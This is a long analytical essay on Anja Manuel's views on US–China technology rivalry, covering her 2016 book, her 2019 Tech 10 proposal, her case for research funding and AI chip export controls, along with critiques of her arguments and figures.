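# Anja Manuel on AI, US–China technology competition and export controls

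## Who is Anja Manuel, and what did she argue about China and India before the AI race?

Anja Manuel is an American former diplomat, lawyer and consultant. She runs the Aspen Strategy Group, a bipartisan group of foreign-policy figures, and the Aspen Security Forum, an annual public conference on national security. Since 2016 she has written and spoken about how the United States should deal with China, at first on trade, climate and defence, and later mainly on technology. She generally argues that the United States should compete primarily by strengthening its own science, talent and alliances, restrict only a narrow set of technologies, and keep talking to Beijing.

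Much of the technology debate concerns export controls, government rules that ban the sale of listed goods or know-how to certain foreign buyers or require a licence for it. In AI, the goods that matter most are the advanced chips that companies use to train and run frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Controls are less effective for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the models can cross a border without a shipment that customs could stop. Manuel came to these questions from South Asian diplomacy and from advising companies, and both influenced what she wrote.

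### Law, diplomacy and consulting

She began as an investment banker at Salomon Brothers in London and then practised law at the American firm WilmerHale, according to her official biography, the Aspen Security Forum's *Anja Manuel*. From 2005 to 2007 she was special assistant to Nicholas Burns, then the State Department's under secretary for political affairs. She worked on Asia policy according to the biography, and more narrowly on South Asia according to the author's note to her 2016 book. She helped negotiate the civil nuclear agreement with India, and has since treated it as the model of how a hard negotiation can build trust between governments. She lectured at Stanford from 2009 to 2019 on American policy in Asia and on technology policy.

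The consultancy, once called RiceHadleyGates and now Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel, dates from about 2010 and helps American companies in foreign markets. Manuel's partners are Condoleezza Rice, secretary of state under George W. Bush; Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser; and Robert Gates, secretary of defense under Bush and Barack Obama. Leading Authorities' *Anja Manuel- Inside the New Superpowers* describes the firm's clients as chief executives and senior managers of major US companies working in places such as China, India and the Middle East. In the introduction to her book, which AbeBooks reprints, Manuel wrote that China and India were the two countries that mattered most to her clients, and that she spent her days dealing with tough negotiators and "unruly subsidiaries".

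This matters because companies of that kind gain when trade with China stays open, which is part of what she recommends. That interest does not prove the clients influenced her views. Her biography does not name them, and it lists other commitments that compete with that interest. She has served on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. She also sits on an advisory board of Applied Materials, a maker of chip factory equipment whose sales to China fall under American export controls.

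### The argument of *This Brave New World*

Simon & Schuster published Manuel's *This Brave New World* in May 2016, during a presidential campaign in which Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders were attacking trade with China. The book opens with two events from September 2015. In Seattle, American executives applauded Xi Jinping politely and sat at separate tables from the Chinese guests. A few days later in Silicon Valley, Narendra Modi arrived an hour late to a banquet so noisy that the organisers had to keep asking people to sit down. Manuel thought newspapers were wrong to give Xi's visit so much coverage and Modi's hardly any.

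Manuel predicted that by 2030 Asia would surpass North America and Europe combined in economic weight, population and military spending, and that China and India would hold a veto over most international decisions. She meant a veto in practice, since no agreement on carbon emissions can work without China, the largest emitter, and India, the fastest-growing one. For years both stayed out, arguing that poorer economies owed less. India therefore matters whether or not it prospers. She expected it to have at least 100 million more people than China by 2030 and to lead the world in energy demand, so a stagnant India would make the climate problem worse.

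She then described two scenarios for 2030. In the bad one, China has used trade and infrastructure to win its neighbours' acquiescence, Russia has become its junior partner, and Chinese and Indian troops have clashed in the Himalayas. A frightened India aligns its military closely with the United States, Japan and Australia. Each coalition arms against the other, and the United States, China and India spend less on schools, pensions and roads as a result. In the good one, people and goods move fairly freely, India and China settle their border, China leaves Taiwan's status to later generations, and countries hold down their military budgets by policing the sea lanes together.

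Manuel based her policy advice on a historical analogy, which she explained to Mercy Kuo in *Engaging China and India*. In the late nineteenth century, Britain faced two rising powers, Germany and the United States. It accommodated the United States, tolerated its missteps and gained an ally. It treated Germany mostly as a rival to be balanced, and after a naval race the two countries fought two devastating wars. Manuel argued that Washington was about to repeat this mistake by building up democratic India as a counterweight to authoritarian China, and that it would do better to treat both countries as Britain had treated the United States.

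Manuel's analogy with Britain's treatment of Germany and the United States is weaker than she suggested. By her own account, British leaders made room for the United States because they believed it would broadly keep to Britain's rules on open seas and mostly open trade. Whether China could be expected to do the same was the point in dispute. The comparison can show that British treatment produced the two outcomes only if the two rivals were alike in the respects that matter, but Manuel herself described Germany as a monarchy and the United States as a democracy that shared some of Britain's values. Someone who thinks German ambitions drove the naval race can read the same history as a case for balancing against a rising power early.

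Her other reasons depend less on the nineteenth century. One is the familiar worry that a defensive coalition looks like encirclement to the country it is meant to guard against. She told International Policy Digest, in *Anja Manuel on Books and Writing*, that China's conduct was pushing its neighbours away, but that too close a partnership with India risked making Beijing "feel even more surrounded". Another is that India is an unreliable counterweight. *A Fresh Take on American Relations with India and China* (Small, 2016) quotes passages from her book in which she points out that China voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly more often than India did in 2014, and that US relations with Delhi were good mostly because India, too, was worried about China.

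Manuel's argument allowed for firmness. Her book says that supporting India and others against China "alone will not succeed", which treats such support as insufficient rather than wrong. Her advice in The Diplomat's *Anja Manuel* (2016) had three parts. First, the United States should be patient with what she called "teenage" powers. It should have joined China's new Asian infrastructure bank and tried to shape it, and it should negotiate rules for cyberspace instead of indicting Chinese hackers who would never stand trial. Second, it should draw clear lines and hold them consistently, above all by sending ships through the South China Sea to assert freedom of navigation, which the Obama administration had done, stopped and resumed. Third, it should "practice cooperating", because joint projects such as the 2014 climate agreement between Washington and Beijing create goodwill to draw on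 in a crisis. She also told Kuo that the naval operations should get less press coverage, so that China could back down without losing face.

On trade, she was an early opponent of what people now call decoupling. She hoped that China and India would eventually join the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the trade agreement that Obama had negotiated without them. She warned that Trump's proposed 45 per cent tariff would invite retaliation, and gave the example of Boeing, which sold more than a quarter of its commercial aircraft to the two countries. She also saw technology as an area for cooperation, and in her 2016 *International Policy Digest* interview she spoke of opportunities for companies in Beijing, Shanghai and Silicon Valley to work together. Of her recommendations that year, this one differs most from the chip controls that Washington adopted in 2022.

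Manuel wanted less change than her book's framing suggests. According to the notes to a podcast with her, the Council on Foreign Relations' *India and China's Brave New World*, she thought the United States was already on the right track in strengthening ties with India while looking for areas of cooperation with China. She was mainly objecting to the turn against China that she heard in the campaign and in Washington. There is some tension between the two aims, however. In *India, US Are Looking Over Their Shoulders At Beijing*, Sharma asked her about a move in Congress to declare India a major non-NATO ally. She called it "very significant" and listed its benefits, including joint weapons research and American finance for equipment. Beijing would almost certainly have seen such a step as balancing against it. Her answer in the same interview was that India and the United States should "hold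 out an open hand to China as well", which leaves open how much military cooperation is too much.

### What the reviewers made of it

Andrew Small, an Asia specialist at the German Marshall Fund, gave the book a favourable but searching review. He found the thesis so simple that it "can sound almost banal", yet more challenging than it looks, because it went against the mood in Washington on both countries. He questioned its timing, since by mid-2016 many security analysts, including much of the Obama administration, had concluded that hopes of China as a "responsible stakeholder" in the existing order had largely faded, at least in the Asia Pacific. He recommended the book as a primer even to readers who did not accept that China and India were open to the sort of tutelage Britain had given the rising United States. His objection about timing matters most for her later work, because patience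 works only if the other side's conduct responds to it.

Wolven's (2016) review, also titled *This Brave New World*, was harsher. He wrote that the historical chapters read "like a reheated encyclopedia entry" and that the recommendations were optimistic and vague ("Cooperate, cooperate, cooperate"). He also objected that Manuel measured everything by growth, treating corruption as a tax on the economy and even violence against women as something that "retards growth". He thought the last third, on strategy, was by far the strongest. The charge of vagueness is only partly fair, since joining a particular bank and resuming particular naval patrols are definite proposals. It does hold for the cooperative part of her programme, where she gave examples of past success but said little about what to do when the other government declines.

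Indian and conservative American reviewers read the book in other ways. Business Standard's *The new world troika* called it well researched but found its observations "not novel" and thought they unwittingly reflected the American position towards India, for instance in scolding Delhi for protectionism. The Wall Street Journal's review, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute reposted as *Two Suns Rising East* (2016), praised a "thoughtful analysis" and attributed much of what was new in it to her conversations with senior Chinese and Indian officials, which it connected with the access her consultancy gave her. Small also thought her business perspective made the book richer. The warmest endorsements deserve less weight, because the praise on the publisher's page includes comments from Rice, her business partner, and Burns, her former superior.

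### The Aspen institutions

Rice and Burns now co-chair the Aspen Strategy Group, and Manuel is its executive director. The Group grew out of an arms-control seminar. Joseph Nye recounts in *The Origins and Culture of the Aspen Strategy Group* that the Ford and Rockefeller foundations withdrew their funding in 1983, and that a Rockefeller officer raised the possibility of new support if the meeting became less academic, more bipartisan and closer to policy. Nye, a Harvard political scientist, relaunched it in 1984 with Brent Scowcroft, a Republican former national security adviser, and William Perry, a Democratic former Pentagon official. Manuel has been involved since 2008. She became director in 2019 and executive director on 22 December 2021, when Burns left to become ambassador to China, as the Aspen Institute announced in *Nicholas Burns Stepping Down as Executive Director of the Aspen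 Strategy Group* (2021).

The Aspen Strategy Group's members are former cabinet secretaries and national security advisers, legislators, academics, journalists and executives. They meet each summer for a workshop centred on what the Group calls "private, off-the-record discussions". Participants may use what they hear but may not name the speaker without permission. The Group then publishes a collection of essays, but Nye thought it more important that officials listened to one another away from Washington. He recalled one who changed his mind about missile defence and another who said he had learned more about Afghanistan in a week at Aspen than from all his Pentagon briefings. Such stories are plausible, but outsiders cannot check them, so the Group's influence is hard to judge.

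The Aspen Security Forum is the public side. It holds four days of interviews and panels each July and posts videos and transcripts. Its newsletter, *The Weekly Leaf*, reported over 700 people attending in person in 2025 and over 600 in 2026, with thousands more online. Guests come from at least 20 countries besides the United States. Manuel told U.S. News, in *Former U.S. Diplomat*, that she wanted to hear from people whom American policy affects "rather than all Americans talking to each other". Some sessions are still closed. At a smaller Washington edition in December 2025, she moderated an off-the-record talk with the deputy national security adviser, Andy Baker. *The Weekly Leaf* (2025) reported the talk but not what was said.

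The 2024 workshop took up AI, and the Aspen Strategy Group's *Intelligent Defense* (2024) collects fifteen pieces from it. In her preface, Manuel asks how the United States can use AI to advance its interests amid competition from China, Russia, Iran and others, while working with allies to reduce the worst risks. She takes rivalry as a given, and no Chinese author contributed, but the pieces vary widely. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, wrote on the security implications of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do the full range of human mental work. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote on AI's promise for security and prosperity. The retired general and former CIA director David Petraeus and his co-author Andy Yakulis drew lessons for the Pentagon from the war in Ukraine, and the former defense secretary Mark Esper urged quick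 adoption of advanced technology. In his title, the columnist Nicholas Kristof has AI either saving us or constructing viruses to kill us. Manuel herself argued for limited, mandatory testing of AI.

According to a note at the end of the collection, the opinions belong to the authors, not to the Group, the Institute or the other participants. That applies to Manuel as well. Her choice of Bengio and Walker for the same volume shows whom she thinks officials should hear, but their positions are not necessarily hers. The same caution applies to the next year's collection, the Aspen Strategy Group's *Meeting China Anew* (2025), which came out of a workshop on relations with Beijing.

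The public Forum regularly covers AI. The Aspen Security Forum's *2025 Agenda* (2025) lists a panel on AI and national security with Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic and Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI, and another on power and influence with Manuel, Petraeus and Walker. The Pentagon withdrew its speakers the day before that Forum opened. Axios' *Pentagon abruptly withdraws from Aspen Security Forum* (2025) quoted a spokesperson who accused the event of promoting "the evil of globalism" and hatred of the president. The break with the administration was not complete, since Baker appeared that December and Manuel interviewed the serving US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, on stage in July 2026.

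The Aspen Security Forum's *2026 Agenda* (2026) lists the Dutch justice minister, a former White House cyber official now at the investment firm a16z, Intel's head of government affairs and the president of the Hewlett Foundation on the main AI panel. A second session, on the spread of AI and digital sovereignty, paired a former director of the National Security Agency with an executive of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. Chhabra returned for the panel on China. Intel, the Hewlett Foundation, Amazon, Anduril and Microsoft were among that year's leading sponsors, while Anthropic and Google gave support at a lower level. Companies with a direct stake in AI policy both helped to pay for the Forum and spoke at it, though sponsorship does not show that anyone paid for a place on a panel.

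Only what Manuel signs or says herself shows her own opinions. In her June 2026 letter to participants (Aspen Security Forum, 2026), she calls AI "a powerful, helpful tool, and also a national-security threat". She also writes that China leads in 66 of 74 critical technologies, and that this lead is reshaping economic and military competition and raising the stakes around Taiwan.

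## How would she have the United States compete with China in technology?

In her 2016 book, Manuel asked Washington to be patient with Beijing, but three years later she was much less forgiving. In *Compete, Contest and Collaborate*, Manuel, Singh and Paine (2019) accuse China of systematically extracting advanced technology from the West, and write that presidents of both parties had failed to persuade it to stop. Pavneet Singh had managed economic relations with China and India at the White House, and Thompson Paine was an operations manager at the payments company Stripe. The three thought Donald Trump's administration had responded to a real problem almost entirely with barriers, including tighter investment screening, new export controls and talk of refusing visas to Chinese students. They would keep some of the barriers and put most of the effort into research, talent and allies.

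### Contest, compete, collaborate

China advances by both illegal and legal means. Hackers and spies steal trade secrets, at a cost to American companies that Manuel and colleagues put at $180 billion to $540 billion a year, though they cite a critic of that estimate in an endnote. Chinese investors also legally buy into American start-ups, Chinese labs use open Western research, and some of the progress is simply good engineering by firms such as Tencent, Huawei and the drone maker DJI. Prosecuting thieves would not stop rivals from reading published research. Much of the evidence comes from a 2018 study for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit that Singh had co-written, so the argument has less independent support than its long endnotes suggest.

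China's industrial plan, Made in China 2025, named ten priority sectors. Manuel and her co-authors single out three where Chinese dominance would do the most damage. They choose AI because it is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. They choose semiconductors because all advanced computing depends on them; China was buying half the world's chips, while Chinese companies made about 3 per cent (16 per cent counting foreign-owned plants in China). They choose 5G because they expected power grids and driverless cars to depend on this mobile network standard. Huawei was selling 5G equipment of equal quality for up to 35 per cent less than its European rivals. In January 2025, Manuel told The Washington Times (2025) that the United States should keep its lead in the same three sectors. Her mention of 5G is odd, because the 2019 paper puts China several years ahead in deploying it.

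The paper's first group of policies, "contest", covers defence. Manuel and her co-authors welcomed the 2018 law that toughened screening of foreign investment, but found it too broad because it defined "critical technologies" loosely and covered investors from NATO allies. They wanted a standing panel of scientists and businesspeople to decide what needed protecting. They would also sanction officials responsible for abuses against the Uighurs. They would sparingly use export controls and the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may receive American goods only under licence.

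"Compete" takes up most of the paper. Besides the alliance and the research money, it includes proposals to make computer science a core school subject, offer loan forgiveness to people who teach it, and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, a science advisory office that Congress defunded in the 1990s.

It also makes an unfashionable case for admitting Chinese students, who made up a quarter of American graduate students in science and engineering. The authors accept that Beijing uses some of them to spy, but would still admit them, give foreign graduates longer work visas, and warn Chinese students that their own government may blackmail them. They want strict punishment for anyone caught spying, and want Washington to find ways to penalise the Chinese government as well. Their main reason for admitting the students is that China supplies much of the best AI talent in American companies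 and that most of these people, on the evidence they cite, want to stay. Sending them home would help Beijing recruit them. The weak point is a proposed federal list of research topics closed to students from "countries of concern", which the authors want kept narrow without saying what should be on it. If it covered most of AI and chip design, the students would be admitted but barred from the work that makes them valuable.

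Under "collaborate", they would accept private Chinese capital that passes the investment screen, work with Beijing on climate change and nuclear non-proliferation, and share clean energy and some health technology. Their example is solar panels, which Chinese investment made cheaper for Americans. Manuel has not applied this reasoning consistently. In 2023 she said the move of American-invented battery technology to China was a mistake to avoid repeating, although cheap Chinese batteries help American buyers in much the same way. Her list of areas for cooperation also shrank during 2019. In a talk that May, summarised in Stanford FSI's *How to Win the Technology Race with China*, she included non-military AI and even some semiconductors, but neither was on the list by October.

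### The Tech 10

The most original proposal is the Tech 10, a group of technologically strong democracies that would coordinate their policies. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea and Israel. Other countries could apply if they accepted the same standards. Ministries of technology, defence and intelligence would run regular meetings. Members would share intelligence and align their export controls, investment rules and cybersecurity. They would also pool money and researchers for advanced AI, semiconductors and quantum computing, and work with companies and universities on norms for the safe use of AI.

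The defensive half addresses the problem that Chinese investors shut out of one country can look for similar technology in another. Manuel and colleagues write that Chinese money moved into Indian technology companies after the United States made investment harder, and cite a rise in Chinese investment in Indian start-ups from $600 million in 2016 to $5.5 billion in 2018.

Those figures do not show that the money was diverted. Congress passed the stricter law only in 2018, the last year of the series, so it can explain little of the rise, though closer scrutiny before then may have played a part. By the paper's numbers, Chinese investment in the United States fell by about $44 billion over the same two years, nine times the increase in India. A stake in an Indian start-up also does not necessarily give the buyer anything that American law protects. The paper reports the same surge in Germany,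 until Berlin tightened its own rules in late 2018. Germany is better evidence of diversion, but it offers less support for a joint response, because its government closed the gap alone.

The membership list also leaves out Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, which builds the machines for making them. Without those two, the Tech 10 could not have controlled the supply of advanced chips. Manuel knew how the industry worked, since she had described chips designed in America and made in Korea, Japan and Taiwan in her May talk. The paper does not explain the omission.

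### What governments built instead

The Washington think tank CNAS (2020) similarly called for a technology alliance of leading democracies. In *Unite technodemocracies* (2021), it welcomed the new US–EU Trade and Technology Council but observed that the democracies still had no common forum.

The nearest equivalent came under Trump, when the State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, a coalition on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. In November 2026 ten governments signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. Seven of the signatories named in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) were also on Manuel's list: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Israel and Australia. The overlap does not show that anyone borrowed her list, since most planners naming America's technologically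 capable friends would arrive at a similar one.

The differences are more revealing. Canada, France and Germany are absent, and Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, the last two of them Gulf monarchies, have taken their places. Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union did join the broader Pax Silica Declaration, which had 24 signatories by mid-November, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. The *Pax Silica Declaration* opens with prosperity, technological progress and economic security, whereas Manuel had wanted shared values to be the condition of entry.

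The San Francisco signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the declaration as political cooperation, with no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations. The State Department said in March that it intended to give $250 million to a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times, in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), could not establish from the records how much of it Congress had provided or the department had spent. None of the five groups clearly corresponds to Manuel's pooled research programme or her norms for safe AI.

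India's role is close to what Manuel proposed. The 2019 paper does not argue separately for Indian membership, but its start-up example supports it, because an investment pact without India would leave open the route that worried its authors. India was not among Pax Silica's first members, but it signed on 20 February 2026, during an AI summit in New Delhi, along with a bilateral statement on an "India-U.S. AI Opportunity Partnership", as PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative* reported. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) links the timing to the coalition's focus, which it considers more AI than semiconductors, and sees Pax Silica partly as a way to promote American technology abroad. On that reading, India matters as a market as well as a partner in defence against China. By the end of 2026, India had signed three texts with the United States in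 nine months, a fast pace for a government that Manuel had once described as an unreliable counterweight. These steps do not yet amount to the joint research she had in mind.

### Can technology-rich democracies act together?

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, doubted that such a group would work. Just after the 2020 election, when several experts were promoting a "T-10" or "T-12", he argued in *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?* that it would have to choose its purpose. Denying China technology requires intelligence sharing and common export controls, while spreading democratic norms requires diplomacy, and a small group would struggle to do both. He also thought the members' interests differed, since European rules on privacy and online platforms would cost American companies money. And because the European Union holds much of the authority over digital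 policy, giving seats to two or three European states would bring in the wrong representatives.

The Tech 10 is open to both criticisms because it combined security and norms, and included France and Germany but not the European Union. Pax Silica largely supports Feldstein's argument. Washington got countries to sign by concentrating on supply chains and no longer requiring members to be democracies, and the European Union joined in its own right. Manuel's best defence is her insistence on narrow controls, because governments with different interests can agree more easily on a short list than a long one. But no one has tested that on the San Francisco text, which doesn't require its signatories to give anything up. In CEPA's *Pax Silica*, Christopher Cytera suggests that a binding version would bring disputes, because Washington wants its partners to coordinate export controls while it allows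 Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China for a fee.

Feldstein also warned that a small club would exclude "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, where Chinese and American technology compete for customers. Pax Silica has since admitted Chile, Kazakhstan and Panama, among others, which partly answers this concern. But *The U.S. government wants allies to pick a side* (Lazarus, 2026) cites a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter warning governments that they could not join both Pax Silica and Beijing's rival AI framework. Manuel's first version of the Tech 10 was far more open. In her May 2019 talk, she said that even China could join if it accepted the group's standards.

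### The case for research money

Manuel and colleagues wanted the government to return federal research spending to 1 per cent of GDP or more, which they called "an increase of approximately $200 billion". This spending peaked at almost 2 per cent in 1964 and had fallen to 0.7 per cent by 2019. Companies made up much of the difference, but Manuel and colleagues argue that companies do not necessarily pay for basic science.

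That figure is wrong. American GDP was then about $21.4 trillion, so going from 0.7 to 1 per cent of it would add about $64 billion a year, for a new total of roughly $200 billion. When Manuel, Singh and Paine shortened *Compete, Contest, and Collaborate* for an Aspen volume, they changed "an increase of" to "an increase to", which fits the arithmetic. The correction helps their case, since the programme costs less than a third of what the first version implied. They also corrected China's chip target for 2025 from 70 per cent of the world's semiconductors to 70 per cent of its own demand, and left out the Indian start-ups.

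In *Winning the great race on technology*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill, Manuel complained that Washington was trying to "hobble" China when it could speed up its own progress. The 2022 CHIPS and Science Act subsidised chip factories and authorised $174 billion for science over five years, a large increase in research spending. The authorised amounts are only targets, and Congress must still vote the money each year. In fiscal year 2023 the National Science Foundation, the Energy Department's Office of Science and the National Institute of Standards and Technology together received nearly $3 billion less than their targets. The request for 2024 was more than $5 billion below target.

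She wrote that the science part of the law "is not funded", which overstates her own evidence. Spread evenly, $174 billion is about $35 billion a year, so with gaps of $3 billion and $5 billion, the agencies fell short of their targets but still received funding. In January 2025, however, she told The Washington Times that the funding had "gotten steadily lower" because basic science has few lobbyists, and she urged Trump to restore it.

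Her main economic argument is that each dollar of government research returns at least five dollars of benefit to society. She attributes this figure to "several studies" but doesn't name them. Any such ratio depends on how many years of benefits the economist counts, how heavily future benefits are discounted, and how much credit the original grant gets when private firms later spend far more to turn a discovery into a product. The average return on past research may also differ from the return on additional spending. Manuel's examples are the internet, GPS and the COVID vaccines, which all succeeded, but a fair average has to include the projects that failed.

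Even a reliable five-to-one return on research spending would not show that the spending keeps the United States ahead of China, because benefits to society need not stay in one country. The 2019 paper lists open Western research among the things China exploits. The rest of her programme would tilt the gains towards America, above all through the people who stay and work there.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership* (2026) that putting $100 billion into research, science education and scholarships, which is close to Manuel's list, would not be enough. He thinks China's factories, subsidies and workforce are too large to beat by competing directly. He would have a group of countries share the cost of many risky experiments aimed at making current technologies obsolete, for example by developing successors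 to silicon chips. Manuel also wanted public money to go to risky work that venture capital avoids, and Mazarr accepts that his plan could run alongside hers. But his paper weakens the hope of pooled research in the Tech 10, since he finds that failures in international technology projects outnumber successes "by a significant number".

The argument also applies better to some technologies than to others. In 2019 Manuel and her co-authors suggested artificial general intelligence as a possible government-backed "moonshot". Private investors have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, far more than the extra research money she sought. Her 2023 proposal fits the present better. It called for a national research resource to give universities the computing power that only a few companies can afford.

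### Adoption, energy and factories

By 2025 she was giving more weight to how widely a country uses AI. At her own conference, the Aspen Security Forum, she said on the panel *Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era* (2025) that the Chinese were "eating our lunch" in this respect. She said that from that September every Chinese schoolchild would have age-appropriate lessons on how to use AI models, including how to use them ethically. She thought Trump's executive order on AI education was good but only "baby steps", with a couple of hundred thousand teachers in training.

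She gave no source for the Chinese plan, and a start date doesn't show how many hours are taught or what the results are. The broader point has better support. Kent Walker of Google, speaking beside her, cited research in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding concludes that the spread of a technology through an economy matters as much as its invention. Google profits when more people use AI, but the idea does not depend on Google. Adoption abroad also matters. Lazarus reports that developers downloaded Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months, compared with 418 million times for Google's.

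On the same panel, Manuel gave the Trump administration "an enormous amount of credit", praising it for making power plants easier to build, for deregulation, for trying to speed up Pentagon purchasing and for promoting American AI systems abroad. The Pentagon's withdrawal from the Forum that week gave her some reason to be conciliatory, but her praise was specific. It was also selective, leaving out research funding, which is among the 2019 recommendations and which she had been asking the same administration to restore six months earlier. Power plants are not among those recommendations.

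She disagrees with Trump about where companies should make chips. The Washington Times paraphrased her as preferring to work with allies rather than upset the existing industry by bringing production to the United States. This follows from her 2019 view that breaking up the global supply web would hurt America as much as China. It fits less well with her praise for the CHIPS and Science Act, whose best-known provisions pay companies to build factories in the United States. Mazarr says the act's $39 billion for semiconductors has drawn more than $450 billion of private investment, so the move to domestic production that she is wary of has at least attracted capital. Leaving production where it is would also keep the United States dependent on Taiwan, where Manuel believes the danger is growing.

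## What does she think chip export controls can do, and is she right?

Manuel has always accepted some export controls but has never expected them to decide the contest with China. She is right that they have not kept Chinese AI models far behind American ones. But they have probably limited China's computing power more than she acknowledges, and her public estimates of the race mostly leave computing power out.

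### From Huawei to "run faster"

In 2019 Manuel and her colleagues wanted to use export controls partly as a punishment. They wanted Washington to guard technology with military uses, but also to put Chinese firms on the Entity List for espionage or for forcing foreign companies to hand over technology, and possibly for directly helping to repress the Uighurs. They complained that the Trump administration had no clear idea which technologies it wanted to protect, or why.

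Their example was Huawei. When the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in May 2019, the company lost the American 5G market, which they thought reasonable, but it also lost access to Intel's chips and Google's Android operating system. They wrote that Android had no bearing on national security and that cutting it off hurt American companies. Their remedy was the advisory panel they had proposed and controls shared with allies. The Entity List names buyers rather than products, so officials could more simply have kept Huawei on it and licensed the phone software.

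Manuel was blunter in February 2021, when she told The Wire China that it was "fanciful" to think you could "export control your way out" of the competition. During the Cold War, she said, the most advanced chips went into missiles and the United States could contain them. Now they power AI, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. She also feared that tighter limits on sales to the mainland by TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, might tempt Beijing to strangle the island to get the chips. She still wanted America or its allies to make the parts that go into weapons, and the government to classify the most sensitive university research and move it to national laboratories.

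The argument about foreign factories was weak. So few companies outside China can make advanced chips or the machines for producing them that Washington could cut off most of the supply by working with a few governments. Manuel partly recognized this. In the same interview she proposed a working group on semiconductors that included Taiwan and the Netherlands, the two countries missing from her Tech 10. She also called semiconductors the most important technology, because whoever has the best chips has the processing power for AI.

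The Biden administration started from the same premise but reached the opposite conclusion. Chris McGuire, who worked on the policy, explains in CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that officials expected the "scaling laws" to hold, meaning that AI models would keep improving as developers used more computing power. If they held, AI would soon become far more capable, and access to chips would matter more each year.

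In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, created a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying it, as Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* reports. In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the stronger H200, and the following month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top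 US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that an enforcement official told Congress Nvidia had sold none by late February. In November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again, adding licence requirements for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).

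Manuel wrote in The Hill in 2023, within about a year of the first rules, that the effort to "hobble" China had made "important inroads" but was "fast reaching its limits". She did not say what the limits were. It was also too soon to know whether the effort was reaching them, since chips that Chinese companies had bought before the ban would go on working for years.

She repeated the metaphor in 2024, saying there were two ways to win a race. One was to hobble the other runner, and "Alan and his team are working on that", she said, referring to Alan Estevez, then the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls. The other was "to run faster ourselves", which she thought should be the goal for America and its allies.

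In *The failure of US industrial policy and ‘China containment’ looms*, South China Morning Post columnist Alex Lo presented the remark as a rare moment of candour "away from the public eye" and as confirmation of what many people in China already believed. He compared American policy to Tonya Harding, the figure skater whose associates arranged an attack on a rival in 1994.

Lo is wrong about the candour. Manuel very probably made the remark on a public panel, the Aspen Security Forum's *The China Challenge* (2024), where Estevez also spoke, and she had used the same word in print a year earlier. Lo's point about the substance is stronger, because hobbling China means slowing it down, which is more than keeping chips out of its weapons. But Washington had been open about that aim. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as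 possible" in advanced chips, a line that came up again in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. "Containment" also suggests holding back a whole country, and Manuel was recommending the alternative to that.

No statement for or against Nvidia's sales to China has turned up in Manuel's articles and interviews. She may have given her view on 10 December 2025, when she spoke on the Aspen Security Forum panel *The China Challenge* (2025), two days after Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China. Her concern for American companies and her wish to keep controls narrow both favour the sales. But the H200 is an advanced AI chip, and she has named both AI and semiconductors as fields where America must keep its lead. If even the narrowest controls would cover the H200, then by her own principles she should oppose the sales.

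### How close are the Chinese models?

Manuel has doubts about controls partly because Chinese AI has become so good. In January 2025 she told The Washington Times that the Chinese were world-class at AI "despite our best efforts", and that DeepSeek's latest model was "virtually as good" as American ones, or in some areas better.

This was about right for the models then on sale. In DeepSeek's own tests, published that month, its R1 model solved 79.8 per cent of problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, against 79.2 per cent for OpenAI's o1. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent and o1 scored 75.7. But OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, so DeepSeek had not caught up with the best models American labs had built.

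Six months later, on the Aspen Security Forum panel with Kent Walker of Google, Manuel said 2025 was probably the year China would "achieve parity" in large language models. She counted about 15 other exceptional Chinese models behind DeepSeek's. Walker called the race "neck and neck", then said the Americans were "months ahead", though perhaps behind in some areas.

Walker's second answer holds up better than her forecast. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), published that September by the US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the best American model tested solved over 20 per cent more software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. The office belongs to a government that wanted American models to win, and it did not test every Chinese developer's models, but a gap that large on practical work is hard to call parity.

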